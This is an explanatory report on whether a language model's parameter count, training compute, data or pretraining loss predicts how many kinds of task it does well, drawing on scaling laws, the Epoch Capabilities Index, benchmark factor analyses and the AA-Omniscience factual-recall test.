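# Can a model's size, training compute, data or loss predict how many kinds of task it does well?

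## What breadth of competence means and which properties might predict it

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. By repeating this operation, the same model can often both write an essay and repair software. Its breadth of competence, or generality, is the range of distinct tasks that it performs at or above a stated level. The direct way to measure breadth is to test the model on many tasks, but this is slow, the tests soon become too easy to distinguish between models, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

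Some facts about a model are available earlier, and with less work, than the results of testing it on many kinds of task. Its developer knows how many parameters it has, how much computation went into training it, what text it was trained on, and how well it predicts text that wasn't in the training data. Developers rely on such facts when they decide whether a large training run is worth the money. Regulators use them too. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act use training compute as one sign that a model meets that definition. How well these facts predict breadth varies from one to another and depends on what one wants to predict.

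### How a language model is made

Nearly all current language models are neural networks, which consist of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers gather an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network receives a passage and produces probabilities for the next token. An algorithm compares these with the token that actually follows and shifts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. This repeats across billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great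 deal of information but is mainly good at continuing text.

Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Developers may train the base model further on examples chosen for some purpose, such as radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences, and sometimes it comes from a program that checks the output, for example whether a sum is correct or code runs. Training with program-checked outputs produced the reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

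The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from size alone. Size and pretraining loss, two of the four properties below, are already fixed when post-training begins, so a base model and the reasoning model built from it can share both and still differ widely in what they can do.

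### Four static properties

A static property is a fact about a model or its training that we can know without testing the model on tasks. The simplest is parameter count, the number of weights. But a mixture-of-experts model contains several smaller networks and uses only some of them for each piece of input, so its parameter count overstates how much of the model is used at a time.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that pretraining compute is roughly six times the parameter count times the number of training tokens. For each token, running the network forward takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. By this rule, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used similar amounts of compute,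 although Gopher had four times as many parameters. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes about 5 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes about 6 × 10²³.

Training data is hard to summarize in a single number. The token count measures its quantity, but its content, such as the share that is computer code or Swahili, matters at least as much. Models tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training text, and a token count doesn't show which languages those are.

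Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text that developers held back from training. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives ln 2 (about 0.69), and 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. The average is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

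Unlike the other three properties, loss can be measured only by running the trained model. Kaplan and colleagues set aside about 660 million tokens of text for this. The measurement needs no tasks or answer key, because the right answers are in the text itself. Losses are hard to compare between developers, because a different way of splitting text into tokens changes the scale of the loss, and some of the held-back text may have appeared in the training data. The second problem is a real concern for Chinchilla, whose developers warned that its lead over Gopher in predicting text might be partly due to having trained on four times as much text.

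All of this assumes that the facts are public. For the leading commercial models they often are not, and outsiders have to estimate them.

### What scaling laws connect

Kaplan and colleagues did the first major study of how these properties relate to one another. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as a power law in size, data and compute. Doubling the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by some 11 per cent, and halving it would take roughly a million times as much. They advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues revised that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. They fitted the loss L to the formula L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where N is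 the parameter count, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never wholly predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. They found that the lowest loss for a given amount of compute came from scaling size and data in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter, and they trained Chinchilla to test this prediction.

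These scaling laws are fits to experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can change between experimental regimes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio of training tokens to parameters only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers now deliberately use far more data per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. A model with few parameters may therefore have had a great deal of training.

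More importantly, neither formula includes performance on any task. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text from outside the training collection, and the loss there fell in parallel with the loss on text from the collection. This suggests that loss on one kind of text predicts loss on another. They left open whether it also predicts performance on useful tasks, and they warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

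A model with lower loss can still do worse on some tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Someone who knew only that Chinchilla had the lower loss could have predicted that it would do better in most subjects, but not which four it would do worse in.

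### Breadth and average score

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), a scheme that separates depth from breadth. Depth is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Breadth is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). AlphaGo, for example, has great depth but almost no breadth, because it only plays Go.

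Their scheme sorted systems into narrow and general, with nothing in between. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposed five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can carry out every human cognitive task. A graded scale is more useful for prediction, since most of the interesting differences are between models that both count as general.

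Two models with the same average score can differ widely in breadth. For example, models A and B both average 60 across ten tasks if A scores 60 on every task while B scores 100 on six and 0 on four.

| | Average score | Tasks at or above 50 | Tasks at or above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Model B | 60 | 6 | 6 |

At a pass mark of 50, A is competent at ten tasks and B at six. At a pass mark of 70 the order reverses, because A passes none. A claim about breadth therefore needs to state the pass mark. Among real models, Chinchilla scored above 90 per cent in four MMLU subjects, and its developers knew of no earlier model that had done so in any. With a pass mark of 90, Chinchilla passes four subjects and Gopher passes none, a difference that is not apparent from their average scores of 67.6 and 60.0 per cent.

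Real profiles look more like B than A. They are often called "jagged" because a system does well on difficult tests but fails at some simple things. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. An average hides this unevenness, so *A Definition of AGI* (2025) recommends publishing a system's whole cognitive profile alongside its single score.

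The list of tasks matters as much as the pass mark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that splitting one test into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight in their capability score, although the questions are the same. Counting passes has the same weakness, because a model that is good at mathematics looks broad if the list splits mathematics into twenty subjects. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also found that current tests miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. Any measure of breadth therefore depends on the list used, and a static property that predicts breadth on one list may predict it less well on another.

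### Three kinds of prediction

Prediction is easiest within a single model family, meaning models that one developer built by the same recipe and that differ mainly in scale. Ho and colleagues, whose method also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score fitted to results on many benchmarks), model capability within a family as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. They assumed this relationship in advance and fitted it to only three families of four models each, so their work is better evidence that the assumption is workable than that it is exact.

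Scores on a single test can also follow a curve within a family of models. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, used OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems to estimate how scores would rise with training cost. A model that cost ten million dollars to train would solve about 64 per cent of the problems, a hundred-million-dollar model 74 per cent and a trillion-dollar model just over 91 per cent. The record was already 94.4 per cent, because users had found better ways of working with GPT-4. The way people use a model can apparently affect its score as much as several orders of magnitude in training cost. The forecast also does not rest on static properties alone, because OpenAI had to test smaller models on the same kind of task to draw the curve.

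Prediction across model families and years is harder because the training recipe changes too. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2022 model, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. It had more than seven times as many parameters as Chinchilla and, by the rule of thumb, used nearly 50% more compute. Chinchilla still beat it on three of the four common-sense tests they shared, though two of those margins were small. Ranking the two models by either size or compute therefore gives the wrong order.

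Performance is hardest to predict on a task that nobody has yet tried on any model. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak claim, that loss falls as a power law in compute, from a strong claim, that new abilities appear as loss falls. They accept that experiments can refute the weak claim, but argue that the strong claim cannot be refuted as it stands because its defenders do not specify which abilities will appear or when.

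Breadth is hard to predict partly because a gain in accuracy on each step of a task can produce a much larger gain on the whole task. Lohn gives the example of multiplication, where one wrong digit spoils the answer. If a product has ten digits and mistakes in them are independent, a model that gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time gets the whole product right about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per digit, it gets about 60 per cent of products right, and at 99 per cent, about 90. Some researchers conclude that sudden abilities are an artefact of all-or-nothing marking, and for many tests they are probably right. But breadth depends on such marking, because a task counts only once the model clears the pass mark. Gradual improvement can therefore still add several tasks to the count at once.

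A weaker forecast avoids the objection. Someone could predict that a model with a given loss will pass between 30 and 40 of 50 new tasks, without naming any of them. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, and it is the more relevant one for breadth.

### Why release date gets in the way

A language model released in 2025 typically had more training compute, better-filtered data, a lower loss and far more elaborate post-training than one from 2021, and it was better at nearly everything. Across models from several years, each of these properties will therefore correlate with breadth, but release date alone would correlate with it just as well.

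Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that "early models are bad at everything; late models are good at everything". He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, with many gaps. A straight-line trend in release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation in scores on the five benchmarks he examined. Once he removed that trend, the average correlation between those benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, in a sample of 19 models. Release date therefore explains some of the correlation between benchmarks, but not all of it.

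Ho and colleagues note that training compute and methods have improved so closely together that it is hard to credit progress to either, so they estimated the effect of compute only within model families. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the progress researchers have attributed to yearly improvements in algorithms may depend on the growth of compute.

A static property is therefore useful only if it still predicts breadth among models of about the same age, or in an experiment that changes that property and little else. Hoffmann and colleagues came close to such an experiment when they trained Chinchilla with roughly as much compute as Gopher but divided it differently between size and data. However, they also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

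## The Epoch Capabilities Index: how far benchmark scores move together

Training compute is a single number, so it can accurately predict how many kinds of task a model does well only if models that are better at one task are usually better at the others too. If skill at mathematics, programming and reading maps varied independently, a forecaster who knew a model's compute would still be guessing about most of them.

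The research organisation Epoch AI compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on the assumption that skills rise together. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index used 59 benchmarks in December 2026 and included published scores for 264 models. It is a behavioural measure, built only from test results and not from static properties such as model size.

### From many tests to one score

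The index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The theory usually models the chance that a student answers a single question correctly, based on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as one question with a score anywhere between 0 and 1.

As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for the expected score is:

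expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50 per cent, because the exponent is zero. A model at 130 is ten points short, so its expected score is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12 per cent. A model at 150 should score about 88 per cent. At 160 the expected score is about 98 per cent, so models above that level differ very little in their scores.

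A benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores on it rise as models become more capable. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's scale, 145.4. WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points on Epoch's scale to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

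Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks. The original fit, by Ho and colleagues, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. The fit can still place the models on one scale because their tests overlap. Suppose model P takes an easy test and a medium one, and model Q takes the medium test and a hard one. The medium test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. P scores 50 per cent on it and Q scores 88, which puts P at 140 and Q at 150. If Q then scores 50 per cent on the hard test, that test has a difficulty of 150. If its slope is also 0.2, P should score about 12 per cent on it, although P never took it.

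The index is least reliable for tests that few models have done well on. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them came from the flat bottom of the curve. Scores near the top of the curve cause a similar problem. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A model that scores 50 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, gets an estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75. A model that scores 95 per cent gets 176 ± 4.

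The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scores are useful only for comparing models with one another.

Epoch AI also adjusts the raw scores before fitting. It rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing earns zero. It corrects for known faults in benchmarks, such as the errors in 43 per cent of the problems in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different settings, Epoch AI keeps the highest. The index may therefore overstate the abilities of a model whose results vary a lot with its settings.

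On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. Ho and colleagues had searched for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced this with a calculation that starts from a wide range of possible values and uses the scores to work out which are plausible. Each model now gets an average and a 90 per cent interval, except for the two anchor models, whose positions Epoch AI fixes. Near the top of the table, Epoch AI has listed GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at 161.7, with an interval of 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5, from June, at 162.5, with an interval that began at 159.3. These intervals overlap too much to say with confidence which model was more capable.

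The new method's formula for random variation cannot produce a score of exactly 100 per cent, so Epoch AI changes such scores to 99.9. Within two weeks of the method's introduction, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. It might do so because the curve is so flat near the top. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, an expected score of 99 per cent puts a model 23 points above the difficulty, and 99.9 per cent puts it 35 points above. A model's other scores limit such a jump, but some models have few.

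### How much of the variation one score captures

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, the part of the variation in scores that all the tests share. Several researchers have since looked for a general factor in language models, often using principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the ones before it.

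If a single ability accounted for all the scores, the first component would capture nearly all the variation and every test would have a positive weight in it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) came fairly close to this result in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, including some trained specially on computer code. The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent.

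All eight weights in the first component were positive, ranging from 0.08 to 0.55. The largest was for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the smallest was for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Because TruthfulQA scores hardly rose with the others, a forecaster who relied on the first component would have predicted mathematics and general knowledge scores well but learned very little about a model's truthfulness.

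Ruan and colleagues cite two earlier searches for a general factor. Ilić found that a single factor explained 85 per cent of the variation on two public leaderboards. Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors from HELM, a large collection of tests, which together explained 82 per cent. The *ADELE technical blog* names the three as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and attributes the conflict between the two studies partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover, and psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people. If Ilić is right, there is only one quantity to predict from a static property such as model size, whereas if Burnell and colleagues are right, there are three, which may not respond to scale in the same way.

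Scores on newer benchmarks are less closely correlated than scores on the ones Ruan and colleagues used. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. The correlation is therefore almost as strong across categories as within them, which supports a strong general factor. But a correlation of 0.73 means that one ranking accounts for only about half of the variation in the other.

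Principal component analysis gives about the same share. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to benchmarks from 2023 and later, using only models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath's hardest tier to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

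The gap between half and 80 per cent has several possible causes. Ruan and colleagues had almost complete data, whereas Epoch AI had to fill many gaps with estimates from similar models. The base models in Ruan and colleagues' data also ranged widely in scale, which makes tests agree more, as does a wide range of release dates. Some benchmarks in Epoch AI's data cover a wide range of dates, such as the time-horizon test that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has run on models from 2019 to 2025. Others cover only models released since December 2024. For someone choosing between models released in the same year, 80 per cent is therefore probably too high.

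Ruan and colleagues found that, within a model family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But even a static property that predicted the first component perfectly would miss about half of the variation in Epoch AI's data. Some of that half is unpredictable noise.

Some of the remaining variation may follow a second pattern. The next component in Epoch AI's analysis had positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer or works through long tasks, and negative weights for tests of video, visual physics and advanced mathematics. Its meaning became clear only from the models' scores on it. The top five were all versions of Claude and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, so it was named "Claudiness". The evidence for this pattern is thin, because the component was only slightly larger than what the same analysis finds in random numbers,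 but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding and on models that act on their own.

### An uneven profile can hide behind one number

A high correlation between tests justifies giving each model a single average, but it does not show that a model is equally good at everything, because correlation only reflects how models compare with one another. Suppose a weak, a middling and a strong model score 90, 93 and 96 on translation, 60, 70 and 80 on coding, and 20, 25 and 30 on puzzles. All three tests rank the models in the same order, but even the strongest model scores only 30 on puzzles.

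The index allows for this kind of unevenness, because benchmarks differ in difficulty. If each benchmark has a slope of 0.2, a model at 150 should score 98 per cent on one with a difficulty of 130, 73 per cent at 145 and 12 per cent at 160. Anyone who knows the difficulties and slopes can therefore estimate a model's breadth from its index by counting the benchmarks on which its expected score reaches the pass mark. The count depends on that mark because of the slopes, as WeirdML and ARC-AGI show. The table gives the index values at which a model should reach each mark, calculated from the two benchmarks' published slopes.

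| | Pass mark 20% | Pass mark 50% | Pass mark 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 128 | 145 | 163 |
| ARC-AGI | 139 | 145 | 152 |

Models can pass two benchmarks at different index scores even when the benchmarks are rated equally difficult, as WeirdML and ARC-AGI are. If the pass mark is 20 per cent, a model that scores 135 on the index passes WeirdML but fails ARC-AGI. If it is 80 per cent, a model that scores 155 passes ARC-AGI but fails WeirdML.

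Real scores don't lie exactly on their curves, so this calculation can't fully predict what a model will do. A model with a higher index can fail tasks that a lower-placed model passes, just as Chinchilla beat Gopher on average but lost to it in four subjects. Ho and colleagues measured how well their curves matched the real scores and got an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The exceptions had a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash doing worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short.

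Epoch AI has since measured such gaps by scoring models in individual fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from one field's benchmarks. A model might have a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2, that difference would raise the expected score from 50 to 73 per cent, which could easily decide whether the model passes.

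Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that, in most generations, Claude models scored above their general score in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general score. The pattern is better evidence of uneven profiles than the Claudiness component because it recurs across models. But the differences are fairly small, and much smaller than the gap between a chess program and a chatbot, because all these models do many things.

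Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the index despite being very capable in its own field. That is reasonable for a measure of general ability, but it means a low score does not rule out excellence at a particular task.

The index also compares models only with one another, so the model with the highest score may still not be competent by a human standard. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a report from November 2026 in which its staff tried six models on tasks from their own jobs. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were at the top of the index, but none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. With that standard as the pass mark, a model's rank on the index would have been little help in predicting how many of these tasks it could be trusted with.

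### Who chooses the tests

These correlations come only from benchmarks that somebody chose to build, run and publish. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, and it can use only those scored between 0 and 1. Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks in the index rely on scores that developers reported themselves, and a developer may report only favorable ones. Epoch AI tries to reduce this bias by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, since both sources publish bad results along with good ones. It has no similar way to correct for developers training their models with particular benchmarks in mind. It suspects that makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others.

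Developers' efforts to score well on many benchmarks could make the general factor look stronger than it is. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a table of results on nineteen benchmarks. A company that wants good results throughout such a table will work on every skill in it, and the scores will rise together even if no skill helps any other. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this a "contingent" world. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises all the scores. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. It considers the Claudiness component slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence.

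The distinction affects how well a static property can predict performance on a new task. In a deep world, more compute or a lower loss should help with tasks that no developer has thought of. In a contingent world, those properties would still correlate with the index, because the companies with the most compute also pay for the most specialised data, but the correlation would fail on tasks outside their plans. To tell the two apart, Epoch AI suggests taking an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, which would bias the sample towards benchmarks that don't follow the general component.

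Neither explanation seems likely to be complete. A general ability that improves every score would not easily explain why TruthfulQA correlates weakly with the other benchmarks. But it would also be odd if developers had spread their efforts so evenly that this alone made pairs of tests from different fields correlate almost as strongly as pairs from the same field.

### Predicting tests that the index has not seen

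Defenders of the index can reply that it predicts results that weren't used to compute it, such as METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of the models with known horizons to relate capability on the index to the logarithm of the horizon, and then predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. Individual benchmarks generally predicted horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. Some, including SWE-bench Verified, did worse than guessing the average.

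This is good evidence that the combined score contains more information than any one test, though the figures somewhat overstate its advantage. Each single benchmark covered a different and smaller set of models, so 0.62 and 0.85 are not strictly comparable, and FrontierMath reached 0.97 on only about ten models. Time horizons and the index have also both grown steadily with release date. Predicting horizons among models released within the same few months would be a harder test.

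Ruan and colleagues fitted their components to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and used them to accurately predict how GPT-4 would do on tests in which a model acts as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal. They found that programming ability drove the results on these tests, so a forecast from general capability alone would have left out the most useful part of their data.

Scores are even easier to predict within one benchmark. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, used the answers of 30 models to choose 5 per cent of a benchmark's questions, then predicted other models' full scores from those questions alone. The errors were small, and their regression beat existing methods based on item response theory. Most questions in a benchmark evidently measure the same things as a few of the others, so a test with thousands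 of questions may test no wider a range of abilities than one with a hundred.

Anthropic has published its own version of the index, AECI, in the reports that accompany its models since Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It uses Epoch AI's method but adds many internal tests. A third-party web page titled *Epoch AI* puts the total at around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's first version also fixed the wrong model's score at 130, because two releases shared the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

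*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read ECI values off Anthropic's chart and found that they matched the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent horizons with an R² above 0.99. The line was fitted to models whose horizons were already known, so this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. The analysis also forecast horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. METR could not properly check the larger forecast, because the longest task in its collection was 30 hours and very few were over 16.

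METR's time horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, so they no longer provide an outside test of it either. Repeating Ho and colleagues' check would require refitting the index without them, or predicting the results of a new kind of test before they come in.

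## Parameter count: the AA-Omniscience test of factual recall

Parameter count predicts how many facts a model can recall well, and most other abilities less well. Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, said on the Latent Space podcast episode *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that accuracy on the firm's knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, tracks total parameter count more closely than any other result the firm measures. He gave no correlation coefficient, but the firm publishes its scores, and several researchers measured the same relationship on other questions in 2026.

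Recall matters for breadth because a model that lacks the basic facts of a field can do little work in it, even with a search engine. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol). A model that takes MCP to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

### What the test asks and how it scores answers

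Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. Every question has a short, exact answer. For a question on the heating value of coal coke in millions of Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that admits to not knowing counts as not attempted.

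The models work without search or any other tool, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, 5 partially and 33 incorrectly, and declines the other 22. Its accuracy is 40 per cent and its index is 7. Its hallucination rate is 33 out of 60, or 55 per cent, because the rate leaves out the questions it got right. If it declined the 33 questions it got wrong, its hallucination rate would fall to zero and its accuracy would not change.

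GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly in the first round of results, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 per cent. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and Grok 4 about 39. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36 per cent correctly but had the highest index, 4.8, because it gave about 31 wrong answers per 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

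The test has some biases. All its questions are in English, many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might favor GPT-5 and related models.

The firm has since replaced the questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy or that the firm had published, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. The firm now includes accuracy and hallucination rate as separate components of its overall index.

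### How closely accuracy follows size

The results in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page and cover the original questions from early 2026. Google makes the Gemma models and Meta the Llama models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.27 | 0.9 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 3.6 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 7.8 | 99 |
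| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 12.5 | 90 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 6.9 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 8.1 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 19.4 | 75 |

Accuracy rises with every increase in size within a family, while the hallucination rate sometimes rises and sometimes falls. A recital of the European Union's AI Act associates a billion parameters with generality, but the table shows that a model of that size can recall little on hard questions.

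Above about 8 billion parameters, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of size. Llama 3.1 gained 11 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Hermes 4, a pair of models built on Llama 3.1, gained 8 points between 70 and 405 billion. Both gains are equivalent to 11 or 12 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

Size predicts scores less reliably across model families. Ling-1T, with a trillion parameters, scored 19.9 per cent, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen3 Coder, which has 480 billion parameters and was trained specially for programming, scored 14.7 per cent, while the general Qwen3 model with 235 billion scored 18.2. Qwen3 VL 8B scored 20.2 per cent but the 32-billion-parameter version only 14.9, so measurement error is at least as likely an explanation as unusually good recall in the smaller model.

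Whether a model reasons before answering can also matter as much as its size. Kimi K2.5 scored 22.9 per cent when it answered directly and 34.3 per cent when it first wrote out its reasoning. That gain is about as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in size in the Llama family. Some of it probably came from attempting more questions, since the model's hallucination rate rose from 48 to 65 per cent. But DeepSeek V3.2 gained nine points from reasoning while its hallucination rate fell from 93 to 82 per cent.

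*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that across 16 models from four families, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, recall rose with the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.79). The Llama models were consistently above the common line and the Gemma and Qwen models below it, but the slope was the same. Training and the choice of data therefore seem to set a family's starting level, and size determines how much each model gains from there.

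### Why facts need room

Skills can be compressed in a way that facts often can't. Someone who learns long multiplication doesn't need to memorise products, but no method gives the year in which a particular university opened. Li (2026) bases a theory of recall on this difference in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. If a university might have opened in any year between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and picking one takes about 9 bits, or nine yes-or-no answers. A model has to store those bits in its weights.

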